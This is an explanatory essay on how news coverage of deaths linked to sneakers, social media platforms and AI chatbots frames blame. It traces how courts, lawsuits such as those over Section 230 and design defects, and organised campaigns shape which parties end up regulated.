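# Press framing of technology-linked deaths, and where blame and regulation land

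## Three kinds of death and three places to put the blame

When someone dies and a product seems to have played a part, journalists can focus on the people involved, the conditions those people lived in, or the product and the company that sold it. Legislators and judges later face much the same choice, because a new law or a verdict has to bind somebody. Three groups of deaths since about 1990 offer some evidence on whether the journalists' choice shapes the legal one.

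The oldest group of deaths involves shoes. In May 1990 the American magazine Sports Illustrated ran a cover story by the journalist Rick Telander about young people who robbed and killed one another for sneakers and team jackets. The headline was "Your Sneakers Or Your Life", which the Los Angeles Times commentary *How Do We Stop ‘Sneaker Killings’?* repeated, and the summary in Sports Illustrated's *May 14, 1990 Table Of Contents* ended with "Who's to blame?" Telander had found the killings on the crime pages of newspapers he read while travelling, according to WBUR's *The Rise Of Nike* (2016), and he took the question to Michael Jordan, the basketball star who endorsed Nike's Air Jordan. Sneakers are ordinary consumer products, and they belong beside social media and chatbots only because people also asked whether the fault lay with the attacker, with the poverty around him, or with companies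 that advertised shoes at $115 and more to children who could not afford them.

Deaths linked to social media have drawn coverage since the mid-2000s. Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, died by suicide in 2006 after a hoax on MySpace. Prosecutors charged an adult neighbour, and the state extended its harassment law to electronic bullying, as Michels (2008) reported in *Prosecutors Bringing Charges Under Law Inspired by Megan Meier Suicide*. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died in 2017. Five years later, the coroner concluded that material she had seen online "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way", as quoted in BBC News' *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict*.

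The chatbot cases are the newest. In 2023 a Belgian widow said that her husband would still be alive if he had not talked to a chatbot called Eliza, Belga News Agency reported. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, all against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

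### Frames and agendas

Communication scholars call the journalist's choice a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them easier to notice and remember, in a way that suggests what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge those responsible and what to do about it. On this account, omission matters as much as emphasis. For example, a reader who learns nothing about the price or advertising of a stolen shoe has little reason to think about its maker.

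Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public and politicians treat as important. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The agenda-setting function of mass media*, argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information in a story and its position. A month of front-page stories could put chatbots on a legislature's agenda without settling whether parents or companies are at fault. However, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, noted that agenda-setting research had by then moved closer to framing by covering the attributes of issues as well as their prominence.

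### User, society, product

A frame can put the blame in three places. *Blame on the user* falls on people directly involved, such as the buyer, the attacker, the bully, the person who died, or their family. The term is loose, since it includes people who have not used the product, such as a boy who kills for a pair of shoes. *Blame on society* falls on wider conditions such as poverty, consumer values, racism or poor mental health care. *Blame on the product* falls on the product itself, its design or marketing, or the company behind it.

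Where the blame falls depends on who, in the writer's explanation of what went wrong, would have had to act differently. If it is someone who took part in the events, or a relative, the blame is on the user. If it is a company that could have changed its design, prices, advertising or safeguards, or a celebrity the company pays to advertise, the blame is on the product. If it is nobody in particular, or the public and its institutions at large, the blame is on society. Many writers fault several parties at once. The Los Angeles Times commentary cites seductive advertising, high prices, gangs and a "warped society" before clearing Jordan and every other athlete who endorses shoes, so "mixed" is the only sensible label for it.

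The rule is harder to apply to advertising aimed at poor teenagers. In July 1990, *Sneakers Do Kill; The Prices Are Murder*, a column by Don Williamson in The Seattle Times, described price tags of $50 to $175 on shoes that he reckoned at $10 or $15, and commercials that left children "who have access to so little" believing that an expensive pair mattered to their search for self. The column counts as blame on the product because Williamson wanted change from the manufacturers, who set the prices and paid for the commercials, and from the athletes who appeared in them. He granted that the fault did not rest "solely with sports figures and sneaker sellers", and his frequent references to poverty could be read as blaming society, but he used poverty to explain why the advertising did such harm.

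James Faltinek, president of the National Sporting Goods Association, replied to Telander in Sports Illustrated's *Letters* (1990) of 25 June that it was unfair to blame manufacturers and retailers. He blamed society instead, attributing the deaths to "pervasive sociological ills" and a value system that prizes objects above life. His trade association represented the people who sold the shoes. Williamson reported the same defence from industry spokesmen, who called the violence a social problem. This argument can be sincere and well founded and still be convenient for a company, which is a reason to consider who is making it.

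Much of the research on news coverage uses a scheme that would hide this disagreement. *A systematic review of responsibility frames and their effects* (Temmann, Wiedicke and colleagues, 2021) covers 68 studies of how media assign responsibility for health problems, and sorts responsibility into three levels: the individual, the social network (family, friends, doctors) and society. Researchers who looked at industry usually put it under society, for example by treating food companies as a societal cause of childhood obesity. Williamson and Faltinek would therefore fall into the same class, even though they disagreed about whether shoe companies were to blame. Bullies and parents would fall under the social network, whereas here they count under the user because they are particular people close to the death.

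The review also gives some reason to treat the product as a separate place to put the blame. Individuals carried most of the responsibility in 29 of the 56 studies of media content, and society did in only 8. Those 8 included studies of sugar, trans fat, tanning beds and gambling, all of which are sold commercially. Coverage of obesity or depression in general, which no single product defines, rarely placed most of the responsibility on society. The evidence is indirect, since most of it concerns chronic illness and little of it sudden death, but it suggests that reporters shift blame away from individuals more readily when they can point to a particular product.

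### Who caused it and who should act

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished two kinds of responsibility in *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989). *Causal responsibility* lies with whoever or whatever brought a harm about. *Treatment responsibility* lies with whoever is expected to prevent or repair the harm, whether or not they caused it. Entman's definition of a frame has room for both, since a frame may include a cause and a remedy. A writer can blame one party for a death and expect another to prevent the next one.

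Fred Danzig, the editor of the trade paper Advertising Age, separated the cause of the problem from the responsibility for addressing it. In a letter on the same page as Faltinek's, he said he thought that family life and values were crumbling, and wrote that "advertising isn't responsible for the breakdown". He still asked advertisers to soften their appeals to young people and to include some encouragement of prudence in their selling. A week later, in Sports Illustrated's *Letters* (1990) of 2 July, a reader named Joseph Brown made a rather similar diagnosis, blaming "moral decay", but he gave the task to families, churches, schools and community organisations, and told the magazine to stop asking athletes to be role models.

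The reverse also happens, when a company is accused and somebody else is asked to act. When Garcia sued Character.AI, the headline of *AI chatbot prompted a 14-year-old’s suicide, mom’s lawsuit alleges* (Greenfield, 2024) followed the allegation against the company with advice for parents on keeping children safe from new technology. In the Molly Russell case, the coroner attributed the death partly to online content, then wrote to both the platforms and the British government, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) records. Only ministers could propose a law, though they had not shown Molly the images, and the coroner recommended that they consider an independent regulator and new legislation, according to *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (Leigh Day, 2022), a statement from the family's law firm.

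The same gap appears across a larger body of reporting. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles from September 2025 to January 2026. Coders recorded a main cause of the harm in 61 of them. Of these, 53 blamed the product, either the AI system's behaviour (45) or the company or its design choices (8), and only 2 mainly blamed a failure by regulators or platforms. Yet of the 60 articles coded for whether anyone called for regulation, 51 included such a call. Hudon searched for stories that tied a chatbot to a psychiatric crisis, which partly explains why so many articles blamed the product. It is harder to explain that way why so many included calls for regulation when so few blamed regulators.

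Because regulation is a remedy, knowing whom reporters blame for a death is not enough to know whom they, or a legislature, will want to regulate.

### Two terms from American law

In a *design defect claim*, the plaintiff argues that a product is unreasonably dangerous because of how its maker designed it. Good Morning America reported that plaintiffs in a social media case, which brought Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to a Los Angeles court in February 2026, argued that the platforms are defective because they are addictive. The family of a boy killed for his Air Jordans probably could not have used the same argument, since nothing about how the shoe was made hurt him.

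Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. It covers only information that someone else provided, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains, which is why plaintiffs prefer to challenge a platform's design rather than the posts on it. Courts have accepted some of these claims and rejected others, although in *Product Liability and Safety*, Davidson and Brito (2026), both practising lawyers, see many recent rulings as narrowing the immunity for design claims.

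Section 230 is also hard to apply to chatbots, because the words a user reads come from the company's own system, not from another user. Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, raised the possibility that AI companies would not have the protection that social media companies had. Congress may also change the law. In March 2026, a Senate committee heard testimony on whether and how to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026).

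### Does the frame settle who is regulated?

The simplest account of these cases is that reporters choose a frame, the public adopts it, and legislators then regulate whomever it blames. If that is right, coverage should change before the law does, and the law should regulate the party that the coverage blamed.

Alternatively, something else may determine both the frame and the regulation. Courts and organised campaigns might do so. A lawsuit gives a journalist a ready narrative, identifiable actors and documents to quote, as Hudon observed of the chatbot stories, and a legislator can use the same material. The victims' social standing might also shape both, if reporters and politicians look harder for a culpable company when they find the dead sympathetic. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", a trace of the interests that competed to shape the story. A frame formed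 this way could closely match the law without having produced it.

The deaths of Megan Meier and Molly Russell, which both became national stories about social media, show why the two accounts are hard to separate. After Meier's death, Missouri passed a law aimed at people who harass others online. After the coroner's conclusion in Russell's case, the British government promised to make the companies protect young users. The press coverage differed between the two cases, but so did the country, the legal proceedings and how platforms selected what to show children.

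## The view that press frames decide

Someone who thinks press frames decide where regulation lands would explain in four steps why Missouri extended its harassment law after Megan Meier's death. Heavy coverage turned a private death into a public issue. Reporters presented a cruel adult with a false profile as the cause. This account of the cause made some remedies look sensible and others irrelevant. Politicians then adopted one of the remedies that looked sensible.

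On this view, press frames can influence politicians without persuading the public. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, noted that politicians react less to coverage than to the effect they presume it has on voters, and that they often treat the news as a stand-in for public opinion. A minister who sees a week of front pages about a negligent company may therefore act against it even if most readers privately blame the parents.

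This view does not assume that reporters are biased either. Entman observed that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because a few contrary facts scattered through an article rarely amount to a rival explanation.

### The four functions of a frame

Entman defines a frame by four functions, and his example of American reporting on foreign civil wars during the Cold War shows all of them. In that reporting, the problem was the war, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgement was that the rebels were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side. Each element made the next seem natural, which makes it plausible that press frames decide where blame and regulation land.

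One sentence can perform several of these functions, though many sentences perform none. A frame may lack one or more of them. For example, a report that describes only a death and a negligent company contains no remedy. Readers could supply one from their own knowledge, or reject the diagnosis, but Entman doubted that most people know or care enough about most political subjects to do so.

As evidence that framing is powerful, he cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. 72 percent chose the first. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options by the number who would die, only 22 percent chose the certain one.

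However, the participants had no prior opinions about this imaginary disease, and the question gave them a list of remedies to choose from. Newspaper readers usually have opinions about parents, teenagers and large companies before they open the paper. Entman himself warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. Experiments on whom people blame, such as Iyengar's, are more relevant to press framing.

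### From accident to neglect or intent

Much of the political argument over a death concerns the second of Entman's functions, the diagnosis of a cause. The political scientist Deborah Stone analysed such arguments in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). A causal story presents a misfortune as a problem that someone caused and someone could fix. Stone sorted these stories by whether anybody directed the action and whether anybody wanted the result.

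| Causal story | The action | The result | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody directed it | Nobody wanted it | A flood sweeps a car off a bridge |
| Mechanical | A machine, or a person acting like one, carried out a design | The designer wanted it | A feed designed to hold attention keeps a child awake |
| Inadvertent | Somebody chose it | Nobody wanted it | A carmaker saves money on a part and a driver dies |
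| Intentional | Somebody chose it | Somebody wanted it | A man runs over an enemy |

Neglect and carelessness belong with the inadvertent stories. These are hard to separate from the intentional ones when the cause is a company, because companies seldom want their customers to die. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of a policy textbook, counts a cause as intentional when someone knowingly did harm, and gives the example of companies that chose higher profits over controlling pollution. A company's lawyers would call the pollution an unwanted side effect. What the company knew, and when, therefore matters a great deal in an argument about a dangerous product.

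Advocates try to show that a harm was not an accident, because an accident leaves them with nobody to make demands of. If they can show neglect or intent, they can argue that the culprit ought to pay and that some authority should have the power to prevent a repetition. Stone argued that the accused try instead to attribute the harm to nature or to somebody else's intentions.

Blame for American road deaths has shifted both toward drivers and toward carmakers. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused traffic-safety panels of shifting the blame from carmakers to drivers, according to Time's *Unsafe at Any Speed by Ralph Nader* (2011). His best-known example was the Chevrolet Corvair, which could flip over when cornering at moderate speeds and whose steering column could impale the driver in a head-on collision. Nader attributed crashes that looked like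 bad luck or bad driving to decisions by engineers and executives. In 1966 Congress passed two safety laws, one on vehicles and one on highways. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, credits Nader's research and advocacy with helping to get them passed.

In *The Culture of Public Problems*, Joseph Gusfield (1981) asked why the blame for drink-driving crashes stayed on the driver, when a fatal crash also involves how well the car protects its occupants, the road, and perhaps a bar that nobody can reach by bus. According to *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, a later appreciation of the book, he argued that researchers and policymakers had made a "drama of individualism" out of drink-driving, with the "killer drunk" as its central character. They blamed crashes on the motorist's moral failings rather than on institutions or physical surroundings. Gusfield thought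 this conclusion reflected political and ethical choices, and that the facts had not forced it on them.

They had good reason to worry about alcohol. According to *Drinking and Driving*, an encyclopedia entry, a driver's crash risk is twice that of a sober driver at a blood alcohol level of .05, ten times at .08, and hundreds of times at .15 or above. These figures do not refute Gusfield's argument, because a death can have several causes, and a drunk driver is still more likely to survive a crash if the steering column does not impale him.

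His account is weaker evidence for the power of the press in particular. In it, mostly researchers and officials defined the problem, and reporters could have got the idea of the "killer drunk" from them. Campaigners also played a large part in what followed. The Communication Initiative describes Mothers Against Drunk Driving as arguably responsible for hundreds of changes to state and federal law.

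### One death, three leads

An invented case shows how the steps are supposed to connect. A 15-year-old boy dies one night after his rented electric scooter hits a kerb. He was not wearing a helmet, and he had unlocked the scooter with his adult brother's account. The council had switched off the street lights to save money, despite complaints from residents. The rental company had stopped asking new customers for proof of age, although its own staff had warned that children would sign up. Three reporters know all of this and write three opening sentences, or leads:

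- A 15-year-old boy who was riding a rented scooter without a helmet, on an account borrowed from his brother, died on Tuesday night, and police urged parents to talk to their children about the risks.
- A 15-year-old boy died in a scooter crash on Tuesday night on a road that the council had left dark to save money, despite two years of complaints.
- A 15-year-old boy died on Tuesday night on a scooter from a company that had stopped asking for proof of age, although its staff had warned that children would sign up.

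| | Blame on the user | Blame on society | Blame on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Children ride scooters recklessly | Public roads have become dangerous | A company lets children rent scooters |
| Cause | The boy's choices | Cuts to public spending | The decision to drop proof of age |
| Moral judgement | He was careless | The town neglected its streets | The company put growth before safety |
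| Remedy | Parents should warn their children | None stated; the reader thinks of street lights | None stated; the reader thinks of age checks |
| Law it suggests | Compulsory helmets, and fines for under-age riders | A minimum standard of street lighting | Compulsory proof of age for rentals |

All three leads are accurate. In Stone's terms, each is a story of inadvertent cause, but the third is close to one of intentional cause because the staff's warning shows that the company knew of the danger. If the reporter cut the warning, the company would look merely lax.

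The third lead also suggests a law that would not have saved the boy. He used his brother's account, and his brother would have passed any age check when opening it. Only the first reporter mentions the borrowed account. Entman was concerned about this sort of omission. It is a strong point in favour of the view that frames matter, because a legislator who had read only the third lead might sincerely propose the wrong remedy.

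On the other hand, the same lead would suit a legislator who wanted to ban rental scooters, cap their speed or make it easier for families to sue. All of these proposals are based on the view that the company was at fault. The frame makes a helmet law less likely, but it does not determine how the company is regulated.

### Coverage and public concern

The first step in the chain has the most evidence. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and compared the answers with the news available locally. Across five broad issues, the correlation between an issue's prominence in the news and its ranking by voters was about .97, where 1 is a perfect match. But the correlation covers only five issues at one moment, and it doesn't establish whether editors were leading voters or correctly guessing what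 interested them.

Later research is more persuasive because it includes experiments and studies that followed the same people over time. *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs's review of his own theory, counts more than 300 studies and reports that the vast majority of correlations between media and public rankings are .50 or higher. The effect is strongest among people who find a subject relevant but feel they know little about it. For newspapers, the correlation rose from .29 among those with the least need of guidance to .68 among those with the most. Parents reading about a chatbot death for the first time probably belonged to the second group.

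Coverage does not always have this effect. McCombs cites the scandal over President Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which received enormous attention, though most Americans did not judge his performance as president by it.

Crime offers a harder test, because the coverage can be compared with crime statistics. *Creating a Crime Wave* (Loo, 2002) collects national polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The share naming crime rose from 6 percent in June 1993 to 49 percent by late January 1994 and 52 percent that August, while the overall crime rate fell throughout.

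The timing suggests that news coverage changed before public opinion did. Three news magazines ran four cover stories on crime in August 1993, and in early September the share of poll respondents naming crime rose to about 15 percent. By the end of the month it had dropped back to 6 percent. Editors who were following the polls would have lost interest, but the evening news on the three main networks went from about three stories a month on crime as a national issue to 25 in October and 74 in January. Four large newspapers also more than doubled their coverage between September and October.

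Loo considered whether Americans were reacting to real violence among the young. Killings of minors had been rising since the mid-1980s, but Loo argued that they had risen for seven years while the polls barely changed, and had stopped rising by the time the polls did change. The first point is stronger, because a gradual increase cannot easily explain a 43-point jump in four months. The second is doubtful, since the same article gives 2,428 such deaths for 1992 and 2,697 for 1993.

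The influence of the press is harder to separate from that of politicians. One of the August cover stories, in Time, featured Clinton's crime proposals. The share naming crime rose by 18 points in one week of January, the week of the president's State of the Union address. Loo gives officials a secondary role because only three of the 25 network stories in October were specifically about the crime bill, but by August 1994 the bill accounted for 54 of 143. Coverage very probably made Americans more worried about crime than the crime rate warranted, but some of that coverage began with politicians who already wanted a law.

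### Coverage and political action

A single event can sometimes draw attention to a problem when months of statistics have not. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls this a focusing event. It is sudden and relatively rare, it causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the harm is concentrated in a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at the same time. An oil spill is a clear example. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland argued that what happens next depends partly on the groups already working on the subject, since some will try to widen the issue and others to contain it.

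A single teenager's death only partly meets this definition. It is sudden and may reveal a danger to others, but the family usually knows about it long before anyone else does. Most people first heard of Sewell Setzer months after he died, when his mother's lawsuit gave reporters a story, so for the public the focusing event was arguably the lawsuit.

Politicians also don't respond to everything in the news. Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 studies of whether media attention moves the political agenda. Almost half found a strong effect and four found a considerable one, but three found a weak effect and four found hardly any. Walgrave and Van Aelst traced much of the disagreement to what each study counted as politics. The studies that found strong effects had mostly measured what politicians talked about, for instance in presidential speeches, while those that looked at laws and budgets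 found much weaker effects.

Jack Walker's 1977 study, one of those with a negative result, examined three safety laws that had passed the US Senate, including the 1966 law on car safety. He concluded that The New York Times had followed the legislative process instead of leading it. If Walker was right, the Senate's work on the car law produced the coverage. Because the law put responsibility on manufacturers, as Nader had, comparing only the coverage with the statute would make it seem that his frame had shaped the law.

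Walgrave and Van Aelst expected the media to have more influence when an issue is new, so that politicians have not yet taken a position, and when coverage is negative and clear about both the problem and the solution. They also expected more influence when one institution is clearly responsible, because shared responsibility produces little action, and when news outlets agree on the frame and keep covering the story, which they rarely do. Deaths linked to a new product meet several of these conditions, at least at first. Coverage that blames society seldom does, because no single institution is responsible for poverty or a culture of materialism.

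They also distinguished between quick symbolic responses and slow substantial ones. A parliament can hold a debate within days of a shocking report, but a government that wants to change the law has to find votes, settle the details and follow its own procedures. The speed of a response is therefore poor evidence of press power over regulation. A hearing in the week after a death may lead to nothing, and lawyers, lobbyists and civil servants have had time to influence a statute that passes two years later.

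### From a cause to a remedy

The view depends most on the remaining link, from the cause to the remedy, but has the least evidence for it. In *The powers of problem definition*, Weiss (1989) described a problem definition as a package of ideas that includes, at least implicitly, an account of causes and a theory of how to improve matters. If a frame contains a remedy by definition, finding the two together proves little. A better test is whether legislators chose a remedy they would not have chosen under another frame.

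Research on agenda setting cannot establish whether press frames decide where blame and regulation land, since most of it measures how important people think an issue is. Walgrave and Van Aelst describe an experiment in which policymakers who watched a television news report came to think its subject more important and government action on it more urgent. That is good evidence that news can influence the people who write laws, but a legislator who feels an urgent need to act on scooter deaths could vote to require helmets or age checks.

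Officials, companies and advocacy groups often have proposals ready before a death occurs, and the death gives them a chance to present one as the remedy. In that case, the remedy may influence which cause the press reports, rather than the reverse. A group that wants age checks, for example, has good reason to tell reporters that the company had none.

Frames may do more to exclude remedies than to select them. Entman noted that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage offered only two responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, immediate war or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation between the two countries was hardly mentioned, so it gained few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. The example supports the view that framing narrows the choice. But Entman also traced the narrow frame to a tacit agreement among American political leaders not to argue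 for negotiation, which suggests that the press did more to make leaders' decisions hard to challenge than to determine the policy.

In 1993 and 1994, the press attributed crime to several causes. Magazine covers featured warnings about both violent teenagers and children with guns, and after a massacre on a New York commuter train, Time ran a cover about an escalating war on handguns. The law that Clinton signed in September 1994 fits both a story about dangerous people and one about a dangerous product, because it paid for police and prisons and banned many semi-automatic weapons. A historian could therefore match some part of the law to whichever frame they picked out of the coverage.

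## The view that courts and organised campaigns decide

In the scooter example, the third reporter knew that the company's staff had warned about children signing up. Somebody must have told the reporter, and a lawyer for the boy's family would have had good reason to. Sceptics about the power of the press think most coverage works this way. In their view, officials, lawyers and campaigners put together an account of what went wrong and take it to reporters, who pass it on, and also to judges and legislators.

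### Reporters follow officials

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of opinion in the news to the range of opinion in mainstream government debate. If powerful officials disagree about a policy, reporters quote its critics, including some outside government. If officials agree, the outside critics mostly disappear from the news, or appear only as protesters and lawbreakers. Editors don't have to order this. Bennett thought journalists "just know" what counts as news and can easily defend relying on elected officials.

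He tested the idea on the New York Times's coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Between January 1983 and October 1986, the paper's news articles contained 889 opinions on the policy. American officials and government bodies supplied 604 of them, and Americans outside government only 139. The House of Representatives resisted military aid for three years, but approved it in 1986 after the White House accused opponents of being soft on communism. Congressional opposition fell from 19 percent of the opinions in the paper to 5 percent. Opposition on the Times's editorial and opinion pages dropped to the bottom of its earlier range, although polls still showed that most Americans opposed the aid.

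Bennett measured opposition in Congress by how much of it the Times reported, so both figures could have fallen because the paper lost interest in the opponents. He also expected indexing to be most consistent in military and foreign affairs, and looser where officials are in disarray. When the first reports of a death linked to a chatbot appear, most officials have no position on chatbots. Indexing then gives a reporter little guidance unless a court or a state attorney general becomes involved.

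### Why a lawsuit suits a newsroom

A complaint, the document that begins a civil lawsuit, contains much of what a reporter would otherwise have to find. It names a victim and a defendant, puts the events in order, states a cause and sets out the remedy sought. It therefore covers all four of Entman's functions before any journalist writes about the case. It may also quote private messages or company documents, and the defendant's press office will usually provide a reply that the reporter can include for balance.

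A court filing also lowers the legal risk of reporting an accusation. American law generally protects a fair and accurate report of a filing against a libel claim, even if the allegation turns out to be false. A reporter who made the same accusation after talking to the parents would have less protection.

Once a case is under way, reporters still depend on the two sides. *Distorting the Law* (Haltom and McCann, 2004), a book on American news coverage of injury lawsuits, drew on interviews with more than two dozen journalists. Most had no time to attend trials or no access to the records, according to *Trial lawyers and lawsuits* (University of Washington, 2004), a summary of the findings. They often relied on what the litigants told them before and after the trial.

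### The route round Section 230

Lawyers have to turn a family's grievance into a claim that a court will hear, and this can change what the grievance is about. Suppose that a girl develops a serious eating disorder after months of watching videos about extreme dieting. Her parents are angry about the videos. Their lawyers would probably reason as follows:

1. Other users made the videos. A claim that the platform should have removed them treats the company as their publisher, which Section 230 generally rules out.
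2. The lawyers therefore look for things the company did itself. It wrote the software that chose each video, made the feed endless, sent notifications at night and decided how carefully to check ages.
3. They turn this conduct into a design defect claim, arguing that the company could have built a safer product.
4. They also describe the injury in a way that does not depend on particular videos. If they argue that dieting videos made the girl ill, the company can reply that the case is really about content. If they argue that the design left her unable to stop watching, that reply is weaker.

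By the fourth step, the parents' complaint about dieting videos has become a complaint about addiction. The company is still the culprit, but the obvious remedy has changed from taking down the videos to redesigning the feed.

Some judges have accepted this reasoning. A federal trial court in California refused Section 230 protection against some of the design claims, according to *Ninth Circuit Signals It Will Likely Not Address Section 230 Questions* (2026) by EPIC, a digital rights group that supported the plaintiffs. In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge denied Meta and Google a new trial after a jury had found them negligent. The judge wrote that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) quotes the judge and a Meta spokesperson, who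 called the plaintiff's theory an attempt to "improperly circumvent" Section 230 and the First Amendment.

Meta's objection has some force. Separating the design from the content is somewhat artificial, because an endless feed of videos that nobody wanted to watch would keep no one awake. But a company that sends a child a notification at two in the morning has made its own decision, whatever the video is. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Meta and TikTok had appealed too early and left the scope of Section 230 for later, as The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* explained.

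The lawyers' wording is easy to find in the coverage of that ruling. The official name of the federal cases, printed on the cover of the State of California's *States' Answer Brief* (2025), includes both "Adolescent Addiction" and "Products Liability Litigation". Axios and CBS News both used the phrase "social media addiction lawsuits" in their headlines, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) and *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported in its first sentence the plaintiffs' claim that the companies "designed their products to be addictive to young users". Even a January report on Meta's side of the argument, Atkins' *Section 230 Knocks Down Addiction MDL, Meta Tells 9th Circ* (2026), had "addiction" in its headline.

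Reporters usually made clear in the text that addiction was an allegation, but a label such as "addiction lawsuits" puts a disputed diagnosis in the headline without attributing it to anyone. According to The Next Web, Meta argues that psychiatry does not recognise social media addiction as a diagnosis. But people called social media addictive long before these lawsuits, so the lawyers may have adopted a popular idea as much as they spread one.

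### What company documents add

If a judge lets a claim proceed, the two sides enter discovery, the stage before trial in which each can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This is one reason the Ninth Circuit's ruling mattered even though it left Section 230 untouched. The companies cannot appeal on Section 230 until the trial court has finished with the case, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

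Documents showing what a company knew can shift a story's explanation of the harm from carelessness towards intent. *Framing Obesity* (Lawrence, 2004) drew on earlier research suggesting that broad policy solutions to a health problem become more feasible when people see the risk as, among other things, knowingly created.

Tobacco is the standard example. *Litigation, Mass Media, and the Campaign to Criminalize the Firearms Industry* (Haltom and McCann, 2014) describes how early lawsuits against tobacco companies failed because smokers had chosen to smoke. A second wave won no damages either, but it forced the companies to release documents that revealed their deceptions. State attorneys general then sued over the public cost of treating smokers, which made the smokers' choices less relevant, since taxpayers had not chosen to pay. In 1998 the main companies settled with 46 states, agreeing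 to make annual payments and stop certain kinds of marketing. The settlement came close to regulation without a new federal statute.

Haltom and McCann then looked for the same effect in American newspaper coverage of guns between 1978 and 2005. They compared 437 articles about lawsuits with 270 articles about gun policy that hardly mentioned lawsuits, and counted the frames in each group.

| Frame | Articles about lawsuits | Other articles on gun policy |
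|---|---|---|
| Gun companies are responsible | 540 (32%) | 143 (29%) |
| Gun companies were deceitful or knowingly lax | 446 (26%) | 49 (10%) |
| Guns impose costs on the public | 273 (16%) | 61 (12%) |
| Gun owners or criminals are responsible | 252 (15%) | 93 (19%) |
| Government is responsible | 112 (7%) | 152 (30%) |
| Lawyers' fees or motives are a problem | 78 (5%) | 1 (under 1%) |

Both groups of articles held companies responsible about equally often, but the lawsuit articles accused them of deceit or knowing negligence far more often. This is what we would expect if reporters were repeating the plaintiffs' evidence and allegations, and it suggests that litigation brings this kind of blame into the news.

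The row on government gives some reason to doubt that lawsuits will lead to regulation. Haltom and McCann suggested that seeking remedies in court distracts reporters from what government might do. The chatbot articles in Hudon's study do not fit that pattern, since most both blamed the product and included a call for regulation.

### When reporters blamed the plaintiff

Stella Liebeck's well-known lawsuit against McDonald's shows that a lawyer can persuade a jury and still get unfavourable newspaper coverage. Liebeck, who was 79, suffered third-degree burns from a cup of the company's coffee. Her lawyer, Ken Wagner, said in Retro Report's *Taking the Lid Off the McDonald's Coffee Case* that the coffee was "unreasonably hot and, therefore, unreasonably dangerous", much the same reasoning as in a design defect claim. In 1994 the jury awarded Liebeck $2.9 million.

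The jurors were sceptical until they learned that the burns covered 6 percent of Liebeck's body, that McDonald's served its coffee nearly 45 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than a normal home brew, and that the company had ignored about 700 earlier complaints. Haltom and McCann found that almost every newspaper story omitted key parts of this evidence. Most articles implied that Liebeck had opened the cup while driving, when she was a passenger in a parked car, and many did not mention that the judge had cut the award to less than $700,000. Columnists and comedians then presented her as an opportunist who would not take responsibility for her spill. Her lawyers had the kind of documents that damaged the tobacco companies, but few members of the public heard about them.

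Newspapers gave a distorted picture of injury suits more generally. Haltom and McCann examined 2,347 stories about lawsuits in five national newspapers during the 1980s and 1990s. The stories reported more than three times as many wins for plaintiffs as for defendants, although plaintiffs won less than half the time. The number of such stories rose about sevenfold from the mid-1980s, while filings over products and medical malpractice grew no faster than the population. *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (1999), a study from the research organisation RAND, found almost no articles on 259 verdicts that carmakers won between 1983 and 1996.

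Frequent reports of plaintiffs winning may not hurt companies, because a reader who sees one large award after another, without the evidence behind each, could easily conclude that people get rich by suing over their own mistakes.

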